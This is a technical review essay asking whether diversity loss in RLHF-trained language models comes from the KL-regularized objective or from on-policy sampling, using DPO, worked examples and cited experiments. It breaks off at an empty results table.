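# Diversity loss under direct preference optimization and what it shows about the causes of collapse in RLHF

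## Why does DPO bear on the cause of diversity loss?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a language model to give responses that people prefer. It makes models more helpful but also tends to make them repetitive, so a user who asks the same question many times gets near copies of one answer. Researchers call a marked drop in variety "collapse". Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured it in Olmo 3, an open family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Sixteen answers to one prompt amounted to about 3.4 distinct answers for the original model and about 1.8 for the finished models.

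There are two competing explanations for diversity loss in RLHF. The target explanation attributes it to the training objective. The distribution of responses that scores best under that objective is itself narrow, so a model that learns it perfectly will be narrow too. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) defend this view in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, describing collapse as "a natural consequence of correctly solving the RL problem". The on-policy explanation attributes diversity loss to the training procedure. During RLHF, the model trains on responses it has just produced, so its likely responses get the most reinforcement and become even more likely, beyond what the objective requires.

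*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) derived direct preference optimization (DPO) from the usual RLHF objective, but a model trained with DPO generates no samples during training. Checking whether such a model still collapses therefore helps to separate two possible causes of collapse in RLHF, the objective and sampling during training.

### Language models as distributions

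A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response y gives the probability of the whole response, π(y). The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses to any given prompt. Running the model draws a sample from this distribution, and collapse is a change in the distribution's shape.

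Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model. Developers usually then train this model with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to reproduce example answers, followed by preference training. Preference training starts from the SFT model and uses a frozen copy of it as the reference model, π_ref. Training penalizes the model for departing from π_ref.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the average of −log π(y) over responses y sampled from π, so it is zero when one response has all the probability and log n when n responses share it equally. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(π‖π_ref), measures how far the trained model π has moved from the reference model π_ref. It is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), again over responses sampled from π, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Because the average is over the trained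 model's own responses, the divergence stays finite even when the model collapses to a single response. If the reference model has ten equally likely responses and the trained model keeps one of them, the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) expresses the negative KL divergence as the entropy of π plus the average of log π_ref(y) over responses from π. A KL penalty therefore rewards variety, but it also rewards responses that are already likely under the reference model, which can reduce variety.

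### Preferences and the shared objective

Preference data consist of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that an annotator preferred. The usual way to turn such labels into a score is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward r(y), and that people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability

σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A reward gap of 0 means an even split, a gap of 1 means that people choose the higher-reward response 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means they choose it 95% of the time. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged. The assumption is strong. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) points out that human preferences are sometimes circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of rewards can reproduce.

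In classical RLHF a separate network, the reward model, learns r from the pairs. The language model then trains to maximise

average of r(y) over responses from π, minus β · KL(π‖π_ref).

This is the KL-regularized objective, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the best policy (the model, viewed as a distribution over responses) would put all its probability on the single response with the highest reward. Rafailov and colleagues say that one purpose of the penalty is to preserve diversity.

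The distribution that maximises the objective has a simple form:

π_target(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Here Z is the normaliser, the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The target is the reference model with every response reweighted by its reward, and a small β makes the reweighting much stronger. Suppose the reference model gives two responses, A and B, equally often, and people prefer A 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. In the target, A is exp(1/β) times as likely as B, which is 2.7 times at β = 1 and about 22,000 times at β = 0.1.

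*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* cites the same formula as proof that a KL penalty prevents collapse, since every response with nonzero probability under the reference model keeps a nonzero probability. The mathematics is right, but the guarantee is weak because that probability can be very small. At β = 0.1, a user would almost never see response B.

### Deriving DPO

The derivation takes four steps. Lambert works through the algebra line by line in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF.

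1. Solve for the optimum. Some rearrangement turns the objective into −β · KL(π‖π_target) + β · log Z. The second term does not depend on π, and the first is largest, at zero, when π equals π_target. This proves the formula above. It also means that maximising the objective amounts to moving the model towards one fixed distribution, a point that GX-Chen and colleagues build on.

2. Express the reward through the policy. Taking logarithms of the formula and solving for r gives r(y) = β · log(π_target(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · log Z. Anyone who had the optimal model could read the rewards off it, up to a constant.

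3. Substitute this expression into the Bradley–Terry model, which needs the difference between two rewards.

4. Cancel the normaliser. The term β · log Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it drops out of the difference. This is the step that makes the method practical, because nobody can compute a sum over every possible response.

What remains is a formula for the probability of a human preference that contains only the optimal model and the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues put the model in training, π, in the place of the optimal one and fit it to the labels by maximum likelihood. With y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the rejected one, the loss for a pair is

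−log σ(β · margin), where margin = log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)).

This is an ordinary classification loss with the same optimum as the original objective, as the example of responses A and B shows. If 73% of the labels favour A, the average loss is lowest where σ(β · margin) equals 0.73, which means a margin of 1/β. At β = 0.1 the margin is 10, and e^10 is again about 22,000.

### A PPO step and a DPO step

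Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the standard algorithm for the reinforcement learning route. In each step, the current model samples responses to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores each response, and the algorithm subtracts a penalty of β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) from the score. A second network, the critic, estimates the expected reward. The update raises the probability of responses that did better than expected and lowers that of responses that did worse, with a "clip" that keeps each update small. The next step uses new samples from the updated model. Several newer algorithms, including GRPO, do without the critic (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*), but they still sample from the current model.

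A DPO step uses stored pairs of responses and does not sample from the current model. It computes the log-probability of both responses in a pair under the current model and the reference model, calculates the margin from these, and adjusts the weights to make y_w more likely and y_l less likely. The strength of the adjustment is proportional to σ(−β · margin). It is half its maximum at the first step, when the two models are identical and the margin is zero, and it decreases as the model learns to rank the pair correctly.

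DPO has no separate reward model, no critic and no fresh samples during training, and the lack of fresh samples is what matters here. In PPO, a change in the model changes the data for the next update, and the on-policy explanation depends on this feedback loop. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that the loop can eliminate diversity entirely in a simplified setting with several good answers and no KL penalty, where GRPO ends with all the probability on one answer. DPO has no such loop. In the original recipe, the reference model generates the pairs, so the data may well come from a model closely related to the one being trained. But the sampling happens once, before training, so later changes in the model don't affect the pairs it trains on.

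### Measures of diversity

Researchers measure the shape of the distribution in several ways.

- Token entropy is the entropy of the model's distribution over the next token, averaged over the positions in a response.
- The branching factor is the exponential of that average. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, read it as the effective number of plausible next tokens, and they found it two to five times lower in chat-tuned models than in the base models behind them.
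- Mean embedding distance comes from a second model that turns each sampled response into a vector representing its meaning; it is one minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of responses, so that 0 means they all say the same thing.
- The Vendi score, from Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues of the matrix of similarities, after division by the number of samples n. It runs from 1, for identical samples, to n, for samples with nothing in common, and so works as a count of distinct responses.

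The measures can give different results. When the number of equally common, wholly different answers in a large sample rises from two to four to eight, the Vendi score doubles each time, while the mean distance rises only from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875. Diversity of wording can also increase while diversity of meaning falls. On story prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that one line of Olmo 3 models used a much wider range of word sequences after training than before (0.23 against 0.80 on their scale), while the mean embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

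None of these numbers separates the loss of good answers from the loss of bad ones, so Karouzos and colleagues recomputed diversity among correct answers only. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the fall in diversity remained. On one set of programming problems, less than a tenth remained, because most of the lost variety had consisted of mistakes.

### The logic of the test

If on-policy sampling is necessary for collapse, offline DPO should leave the model about as diverse as the reference model. If the target is sufficient, DPO should lose about as much diversity as PPO, because the two have the same target when β and the reward are the same. DPO might also lose a good deal of diversity but less than PPO, in which case sampling would add to a loss that has another source.

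A fair comparison must use the reference model as its baseline, because SFT can remove much of the diversity before preference training begins. In Olmo 3, SFT removed 62% of the base model's mean embedding distance in one line of models and 38% in another. The comparison must also match the scale of the rewards as well as β, because the two affect the target only through the ratio r/β, so doubling every reward sharpens it exactly as much as halving β. In principle, a reward model and a DPO model trained on the same pairs share a reward scale, since the preference rates fix the reward gaps. Finished models from different developers, trained on different data, do not share one.

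Even a fair comparison supports the target explanation only under two conditions. The first is that DPO pursues the same target as PPO. The derivation establishes this for a model that minimizes the loss on data that follow the Bradley–Terry model and cover the relevant responses. A run that doesn't reach the minimum has no such guarantee. Raheja and Pochhi note that DPO enforces its KL constraint only at the optimum, whereas PPO applies the KL penalty to every sample during training.

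The other condition is that DPO adds no narrowing of its own. Its loss depends only on the margin, which, as Lambert notes, can grow even while the probabilities of both responses fall. The lost probability then has to go to responses outside the pair. If most of it went to those that were already the most likely, DPO would produce a collapse caused by neither the target nor on-policy sampling. None of the measures above could distinguish such an effect of the offline optimizer from a collapse caused by the target.

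Some conclusions depend on these conditions more than others. A clear collapse under DPO would show that collapse does not require on-policy sampling, whatever the mechanism. Attributing that collapse to the target requires both conditions. Diversity preserved under DPO but lost under PPO would point to sampling as the cause only if DPO had reached the target, because a model that has barely moved from its reference model would keep its diversity anyway.

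## How much diversity loss does the shared target itself predict?

The rewards, the reference model and β together determine the probability of every response in the target, and so determine how much variety a perfectly trained model would lose. GX-Chen and colleagues compare two responses at a time, which cancels the normaliser Z:

π_target(y₁)/π_target(y₂) = (π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β).

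The target's odds between two responses are the reference model's odds multiplied by a factor that depends only on β and the difference between the responses' rewards.

If the reference model gives both responses equally often, their odds depend only on the factor, which grows exponentially with the reward gap. For a gap of 0.1 at β = 0.001, a setting GX-Chen and colleagues call common, the factor is e^100, or about 2.7 × 10^43. If the rewards are equal, the factor is 1 for every β, so lowering β doesn't change the odds the two responses had in the reference model.

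### A 60/40 preference

Suppose 60% of raters prefer response A to response B, and the reference model produces the two equally often. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The target therefore gives A exp(ln 1.5/β) = 1.5^(1/β) times the probability of B.

| | Odds of A to B | Share of A | Entropy | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
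| Reference model | 1 to 1 | 50% | 0.693 | 2.00 |
| Target, β = 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% | 0.673 | 1.96 |
| Target, β = 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98.3% | 0.086 | 1.09 |
| Target, β = 0.01 | 4 × 10^17 to 1 | almost 100% | almost 0 | 1.00 |

The last column is the exponential of the entropy. At β = 1 the target reproduces the split among the raters and loses almost no variety. At β = 0.1 a user would see B about once in 59 answers, although two raters in five prefer it.

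Developers usually use β values at the lower end of this table. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put the typical β for both RLHF and DPO between 0.01 and 0.1. They prove the same power law for a population of disagreeing raters, and calculate that an 80/20 split becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001% at β = 0.1. Some of this sharpening may be useful if the minority labels are mistakes, as Slocum and colleagues think many are in the dataset they use, because it filters out those mistakes as a majority vote would.

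With more than two responses, even slight preferences add up. Suppose the reference model gives ten responses equally often and their rewards are spaced 0.1 apart, so that raters prefer each one to the next only 52.5% of the time. The effective number of responses in the target is then about 9.6 at β = 1, 2.8 at β = 0.1 and 1.0 at β = 0.01.

The exponential also amplifies errors in the rewards. Suppose raters overall are evenly split between A and B, and ten of them vote. Three times in four, the vote will be 6–4 or more lopsided, and a reward fitted exactly to that vote gives odds of at least 58 to 1 at β = 0.1. A real model averages out some of this noise by pooling evidence from many pairs, but the target can still be narrow where raters have no overall preference.

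Researchers disagree about which part of the objective causes the loss of diversity. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the KL penalty, because a single coefficient, β, controls both the penalty's entropy bonus and its pull towards the reference model. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the reward term and treats the penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. They mostly disagree about which term to change. The reward and β affect the target only through their ratio, so "rewards too strong" and "penalty too weak" describe the same target.

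### When the target loses little

The prediction is very different when a checker only marks each answer right or wrong, as is common in training on mathematics. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that as β approaches zero, the target approaches a "filtered model", which is the base model with the wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to add to one. The correct answers therefore keep the same probabilities relative to each other as in the base model.

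GX-Chen and colleagues count this case as collapse too, because they call a target diverse only if all high-reward responses have a high probability. A base model that gives one correct solution 99% of the time and another 1% fails that standard before training begins, and the target preserves the imbalance. But the target has lost no variety among correct answers relative to the reference model, which is the comparison that matters for DPO.

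Overall entropy can still fall sharply. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) shows that a model's entropy is close to an average of the entropy among its correct answers and the entropy among its wrong ones, weighted by accuracy. It also shows that entropy is usually several times higher among the wrong answers. If entropy is 10 among correct answers and 40 among wrong ones, raising accuracy from 50% to 90% cuts the average from 25 to 13 without removing any correct answers.

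Preference rewards seldom tie exactly, so they lack this protection. As β approaches zero, the target puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward. But lowering β can make the target more balanced before it makes it narrower. GX-Chen and colleagues consider two good responses with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, where the reference model produces the lower-reward one about 6.7 times as often as the other. At a large β, the lower-reward response is more likely under the target. The two are equally likely at β ≈ 0.13, and below that the target increasingly favours the higher-reward response.

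### Preference collapse

The reference model can also hide a preference that most people share. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which the trained model virtually ignores a minority view. Without a KL penalty, a 51% majority is enough to cause it. The penalty introduces the reference model's bias, and Xiao and colleagues stress that this bias remains even with a perfect reward model.

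For example, suppose the reference model produces response A 99 times as often as response B, and 60% of raters prefer B. At β = 1, A is still 66 times as likely as B under the target. At β = 0.1, A is 1.7 times as likely, and B becomes the more likely response only when β is below about 0.09.

Xiao and colleagues tested how often reference models are this lopsided by drawing two responses to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and comparing their probabilities. In most pairs, one response had nearly all of the combined probability, whereas the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suggest that length is the cause, because every extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number below one. If that is right, the finding has little to do with variety. A diverse model can give each of millions of different long answers a tiny probability and still make one answer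 far more probable than another.

Matching preferences did not preserve variety under their own remedy either. The remedy replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus for responses that are plausible under the reference model, so the optimum follows the raters' split among those responses. The trained models matched the reward model's pairwise preferences more closely, but their measured entropy was lower than under ordinary RLHF in all 18 configurations.

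The ordinary RLHF runs in the same experiments also give a rough test of the effect of β. Cutting β from 1 to 0.1 lowered entropy from 1.05 to 0.92 in Llama-2-7B, as the target explanation would suggest, but entropy hardly changed in OPT-1.3B (1.84 against 1.85).

### Changing the target

GX-Chen and colleagues draw a strong conclusion from the ratio formula. In the published version of their paper they argue that the objective induces collapse "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used". If so, a different optimizer will not restore diversity but a different target will. They test the second half of this claim with Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which alters the rewards and leaves the rest of the training algorithm alone:

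1. Choose a threshold τ above which a response counts as good.
2. Among the good responses in the current batch, pick the one that is most likely under the reference model. This is the anchor, z.
3. Replace the reward of every good response y with r(z) + β · (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)).

A good response gets a larger bonus the rarer it is under the reference model. Putting the new reward into the target formula cancels π_ref(y), so every good response gets the same target probability as the anchor. Responses below the threshold keep their old rewards.

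The clearest experiment used Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model. The prompt asked for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and any correctly formatted answer earned a reward of 1. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one answer. With MARA, many runs learned to give both answers about equally often. The two sets of runs used the same on-policy algorithm but different rewards, so the difference in results is good evidence that the target affects diversity.

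The shared target explains the ordinary runs less well. Both answers earn the same reward, so the target keeps the base model's odds between them. It predicts the complete loss of one answer only if the base model almost never gave it. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the base model gave more often. But a run that settles on 2 has reversed the target's odds, so something other than the target must have contributed.

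The effects were smaller on open-ended chat. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B against a reward model and sampled ten answers to each test prompt. They compared MARA with GRPO and with RLOO, another on-policy algorithm.

| | Reward from a second reward model | Distinct answers out of ten | Mean embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
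| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, usual KL penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The forward KL penalty in the last row averages over the reference model's responses instead of the trained model's. The standard errors on the counts of distinct answers are about 0.25, so ordinary training caused no clear loss on that measure, and MARA with the usual penalty produced no clear gain. That version of MARA had the lowest embedding distance in the table.

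A third set of experiments applied MARA to a model that designs drug molecules, with a limit of 10,000 reward evaluations. MARA found more unique high-scoring molecules than the standard algorithm on two tasks (6,834 against 6,569, and 5,635 against 5,433), but its molecules were no more varied in structure.

All of these experiments trained models on their own samples. They show that changing the target can change the outcome of on-policy training, but they don't test whether an offline method such as DPO collapses under the original target. For DPO, the claim that the algorithm makes no difference rests on the mathematics of the optimum, so it depends on whether DPO reaches that optimum.

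### Checking the prediction

The target never removes a response entirely, so the target explanation predicts only a degree of narrowing. Confirming it requires showing that a trained model is as narrow as its target, not just that it is narrow, and this takes a reward known independently of the model. Without one, the explanation is unfalsifiable, because any model that gives every response some probability is the exact optimum for the reward β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). A DPO model comes with no other reward, so a fair test needs a separate reward model or an artificial task with a known reward.

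GX-Chen and colleagues ran such a test on an artificial task with 100 possible outputs, where they could calculate the target exactly. Two of the outputs were the pair of responses with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, for which the formula predicts a switch at β ≈ 0.13. As predicted, the trained policy favoured the common response at β = 0.15 and the higher-reward one at β = 0.10. But the policy was a list of 100 adjustable probabilities, so it could represent any target.

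Dymetman argues that collapse can occur even when the target is diverse, because a language model may be unable to represent the target exactly. In his example, there are five possible outputs, three of them valid. One candidate policy stays close to the filtered model and gives a valid answer 93% of the time. A second gives a valid answer 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. If the model could represent only these two policies, the second would score higher on the KL-regularized objective at any β below about 0.06. The collapse would then come from the objective combined with the model's limits, so the target's entropy alone would not predict it.

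Two models trained towards the same target can differ in diversity if neither fully reaches it, because the result depends on how training measures distance from the target. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (2023) trained models towards the same targets with different measures of distance. Minimising KL(π‖π_target), as the RLHF objective does, gave high alignment and low diversity. Minimising KL(π_target‖π), which heavily penalises a model for missing responses that the target includes, gave low alignment and high diversity.

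*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) offers some of the most direct evidence on how far trained policies are from their targets in real language models. It estimated the KL divergence between PPO-trained policies and their true targets in both directions. The estimates were between 0.87 and 1.32 in two settings. In a third they were 19.4 and 14.1, so PPO had clearly not reached the optimum there. These figures don't show whether the policies were narrower or broader than their targets.

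Even the smallest of those divergences is too large to show that the model's diversity is close to the target's. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure diversity by the probability that two independent answers match, and prove that this probability differs between target and model by at most the square root of KL(π_target‖π). A divergence of 0.87 therefore allows a difference of up to 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound guarantees agreement within 0.1 only if the divergence is 0.01 or less.

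Skobelev and colleagues also divide a trained policy's concentration into a part that comes from the objective and a part that comes from estimation and optimization, but they do not measure how much each contributes. In the 60/40 example, the objective alone raises the probability that two answers coincide from 0.50 to 0.97 at β = 0.1. For a language model, one could try to estimate the objective's part by drawing many responses from the reference model and weighting each by exp(r(y)/β). When β is small, though, a single response tends to take almost all the weight, so the estimate depends on which responses happened to be sampled.

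## How could on-policy training narrow a model beyond its target?

Early measurements of PPO made the on-policy explanation attractive. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained models to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with PPO, and compared 16 summaries of each post. In OPT-6.7B, the mean embedding distance between summaries of the same post was 0.45 after SFT and 0.06 after PPO. The SFT model was also the reference model, so the whole loss occurred during PPO. Initial experiments on instruction following showed no meaningful difference, perhaps because the diversity measures are better suited to short outputs.

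A narrow target could produce the same result. Best-of-N sampling can test this because it approximates the KL-regularized optimum without policy gradients. It draws N responses from the SFT model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. If its summaries were as uniform as PPO's at a similar reward, the target would be enough to explain the uniformity. But Kirk and colleagues reported best-of-N diversity only across inputs, comparing single summaries of different posts. On that measure, best-of-N (0.71) and PPO (0.73) were both close to SFT (0.73) in OPT-6.7B. Best-of-N must narrow the answers to a single prompt somewhat. If the SFT model has a great many equally likely responses with different scores, best-of-64, the setting for the OPT models, cuts their effective number by a factor of about 24.

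Kirk and colleagues' test of β is better evidence of whether PPO reached its target. The target approaches the SFT model as β grows, so a heavy enough penalty should restore diversity. They tried values from 0.01 to 1 and found that higher penalties made the summaries less diverse and generally worse. PPO probably didn't reach the target in some of these runs, although the result doesn't show why.

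### The feedback loop

Proponents of the on-policy explanation attribute the narrowing to the update rule. In *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, Turner and Einhorn argue that policy-gradient methods such as PPO allow unlimited updates from one kind of reward. In their example, a model completes "We had a" with "wedding", which earns a reward of 1, or "party", which earns 0.5. Each "party" lowers the running estimate of the expected reward, so the next "wedding" again earns more than expected and becomes more likely. The probability of "wedding" rises from 0.5 to 0.88 in four steps and continues towards 1.

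This example has no KL penalty, and "wedding" earns more reward, so the best policy also says "wedding" every time. The example therefore shows collapse onto the target rather than beyond it. In a later footnote, Turner reports coming to think that RLHF is less responsible for mode collapse in language models.

Two responses with equal rewards make a better test. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* derives how the odds between responses i and j change under gradient ascent on the expected reward:

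rate of change of log(p_i/p_j) = p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j.

Here p is a response's current probability and a is its advantage, the reward minus the model's current average reward. The factor p appears because the algorithm can reinforce a response only when the model samples it. Two equally good responses have the same advantage, but the model samples the more likely one more often, so that one gains more.

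Suppose a model gives correct answer A 60% of the time, correct answer B 20% and a wrong answer 20%. Removing the wrong answer and rescaling would leave A three times as likely as B. Following the equation until the wrong answer's share falls to 1% instead gives A 90% and B 9%, making A about 10 times as likely as B. The calculation uses exact averages, so sampling noise doesn't cause the extra narrowing.

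The proof in *Expected Return* covers only an objective made of reward alone, though the paper presents collapse as inevitable. A KL penalty lowers a response's effective reward as its probability rises relative to the reference model. At the target, r(y) − β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) is the same for every response, so all advantages are zero and the loop stops. If gradients are exact and the model can represent the target, the loop can delay the model's arrival there but doesn't move the target. The delay may be long, though, because a small β corrects imbalances only weakly. At β = 0.01, raising the odds of A to B from 3:1 to 10:1 lowers A's effective reward relative to B's by only 0.012.

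### Chance and two equally good responses

Training uses a limited number of samples, which adds a source of narrowing that the equation leaves out. Suppose a model gives responses A and B equally often, and both earn the same reward. In each round it produces ten responses, and training sets its new probabilities to the proportions in that sample. Only about a quarter of samples split 5–5. If the first sample contains six As, the next ten responses come from a 60/40 model, and nothing in training moves it back to 50/50.

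The expected share of A stays at 50%, because neither response has an advantage. But the probability that two answers differ falls by a tenth per round on average, from 50% at the start to 17% after ten rounds and less than 1% after forty. Eventually one of the two responses disappears, with equal probability for each.

Real training takes smaller steps. If the model moves a tenth of the way towards the sample proportions in each round, the probability that two answers differ takes about 690 rounds to halve. The speed of this drift depends on the step size and the number of samples, neither of which affects the target.

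GRPO and RLOO subtract an average reward within each group of samples, so a group of equally good responses produces no update. The model therefore drifts toward the more common of two good responses only when the group also contains worse ones. If a group contains the correct answers A, A and B and one wrong answer, A gets twice as much reinforcement as B. A KL penalty opposes this drift by giving the rarer response a higher effective reward, but only when the model samples that response. If every response in the group is A, they all have the same penalized reward, so the penalty doesn't correct the drift.

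Such drift could explain why, in some runs, GX-Chen and colleagues' model, when asked for 1 or 2, settled on the number it had originally given less often. They hold, however, that the target is enough to cause collapse. Preference data for DPO can also contain chance imbalances, but the pairs are fixed, so an imbalance in one update can't change the data for the next.

### When does entropy fall?

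An update's effect on entropy is easiest to derive for a single token position. The model assigns each possible token i a score z_i, called a logit, and a probability p_i proportional to exp(z_i).

1. A policy-gradient step of size α changes each logit by α · p_i · A_i on average, where A_i is the token's advantage.
2. A small change δz_i in the logits changes each probability by p_i · (δz_i − the average of δz).
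3. Entropy therefore changes by −Cov(log p, δz), where the covariance is over tokens drawn from the model.
4. Substituting the first step into the third gives ΔH ≈ −α · Cov(log p, p · A).

Entropy falls when the tokens with high advantages are mostly those that were already likely. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) derive a more general version of this result for neural networks, in which changing one token's probability also affects others. They expect probability and advantage to be positively correlated when a model starts out well suited to a task, because its likely choices are then often right.

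Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* that raising a token's logit lowers the entropy H if the token's probability is above e^(−H), and raises it if the probability is below. This threshold is one divided by the effective number of tokens at that position. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, it is about 0.45, so rewarding the first token narrows the distribution and rewarding either of the others broadens it.

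Wang and colleagues confirmed the direction of these effects by training Qwen2.5 models on mathematics while blocking some of the updates. In rewarded responses, entropy fell when they kept only the updates to likely tokens and rose when they kept only those to unlikely tokens. Both effects reversed in penalized responses. They also prove that the contributions of sampled tokens to the change in entropy cancel on average if every token receives an update of the same size and direction. Sampling from the current model therefore doesn't reduce entropy, to first order, unless the advantages favour likely tokens. The chance drift between A and B is a second-order effect.

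A correlation between reward and probability also narrows the target. Raising 1/β by a small amount ε adds ε · r(y) to each response's log-probability, up to a constant, so entropy changes by about −ε · Cov(log π, r). Both explanations therefore predict a fall in entropy during on-policy training. They differ in the extra factor p in the policy-gradient result, which gives likely tokens more weight than the target does.

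### Repeated updates and clipping

PPO usually makes several updates from each batch of samples. For instance, Kirk and colleagues made four passes over each batch. Petrenko and colleagues argue that this reuse amplifies the loss of entropy, because the model changes more before new samples replace the old ones.

Clipping limits how far the model moves. PPO stops reinforcing a token once its probability exceeds 1 + ε times its value at sampling, and stops penalizing it once the probability falls below 1 − ε times that value. Petrenko and colleagues prove that this bounds the change in entropy at each position. With ε = 0.2, entropy can fall by at most 20% before the model draws new samples, so it can still fall by up to 89% over ten rounds of sampling.

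The upper clipping limit mostly affects rare tokens. A token with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching it, whereas one with a probability of 0.01 reaches it at 0.012. The upper limit therefore blocks some updates that would have increased entropy. The lower limit helps preserve entropy by protecting rare tokens from further penalties, so the net effect depends on the balance between the two. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and keeps more entropy.

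Petrenko and colleagues compared these algorithms on Qwen3 models, using competition mathematics and AppWorld, a set of tasks in which a model operates software tools. RLOO made one update per batch, so it always trained on samples from the current model. GRPO went through each batch twice in smaller pieces, so its later updates used slightly outdated samples. GRPO lost nearly 90% of its entropy, and RLOO lost considerably less. The two also scale their advantages differently, but that probably doesn't explain the difference in entropy loss, because LOOP, which combines RLOO's advantages with repeated, clipped updates, behaved much like GRPO.

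These algorithms all maximise expected reward, so the difference in entropy is good evidence that the training procedure matters. The difference also undermines the simplest form of the on-policy explanation, since the strictly on-policy method kept more entropy. Much of GRPO's drop in entropy seems to come from reusing samples. DPO reuses the same pairs throughout training, so avoiding on-policy sampling may not protect it from every effect of this kind.

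Rounding errors may have caused part of the collapse in earlier experiments. Common training software rounds log-probabilities to a 16-bit format before calculating the ratios for clipping. Petrenko and colleagues show that this biases the ratios upwards, so rewarded tokens reach the upper limit too early and penalized tokens reach the lower limit too late. After they removed this rounding and trained in a more precise 16-bit format, entropy rose in a DAPO run where it had previously collapsed.

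Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, study a more severe failure, in which accuracy itself suddenly drops late in training. They group responses into "strategies" that the same updates tend to reinforce together. These strategies roughly match different methods of solving a problem. They prove that, under certain conditions on the training settings, GRPO and two related algorithms concentrate nearly all the probability on one strategy. In their experiments, adding a KL penalty did not prevent the drop in accuracy.

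Huang and colleagues also prove that a KL-regularized optimum can concentrate on one strategy when the reward gap is large relative to β, which would support the target explanation. But they treat each strategy as having a single effective reward. When a checker marks individual responses right or wrong, the target is much less extreme. If one strategy is right 90% of the time and another 50%, the optimum multiplies the odds of the first over the second by at most 1.8, however small β is. Concentration far beyond that would have to come from the training process.

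Most of these results come from tasks with automatically checked answers. On human preference data, *Back to Basics* (2024) found that RLOO and three other methods had similar diversity in single words, and that methods that reached higher rewards had slightly less diversity in word pairs. PPO's answers averaged 16 tokens, the shortest of any method, which makes its diversity hard to compare with that of the others.

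### When the model cannot represent the target

Another possible cause of narrowing would remain even with unlimited samples. The KL-regularized objective minimizes the reverse KL divergence, KL(π‖π_target), which heavily penalizes the model for giving responses that the target makes very unlikely, but only lightly for omitting some that the target makes likely. If the target splits its probability equally between two responses and the model gives only one of them, the reverse KL divergence is 0.69 nats, whereas KL(π_target‖π) is infinite.

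Dymetman argues that a language model can easily learn to produce one valid answer, since it only has to make the right token likely at each step. Covering all valid answers in the right proportions requires it to coordinate its choices across the whole response. If the model can't match the target exactly, the best available compromise may therefore be very narrow.

Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match, which makes 9 of the 27 sequences valid. The policy chooses each token by looking only at the previous one, so it cannot check whether the third matches the first. It starts with an effective number of about 22 sequences, and the filtered model, with invalid sequences removed, has about 7. Training gave these results:

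| β | Effective number of sequences | Share of the most common sequence |
|---|---|---|
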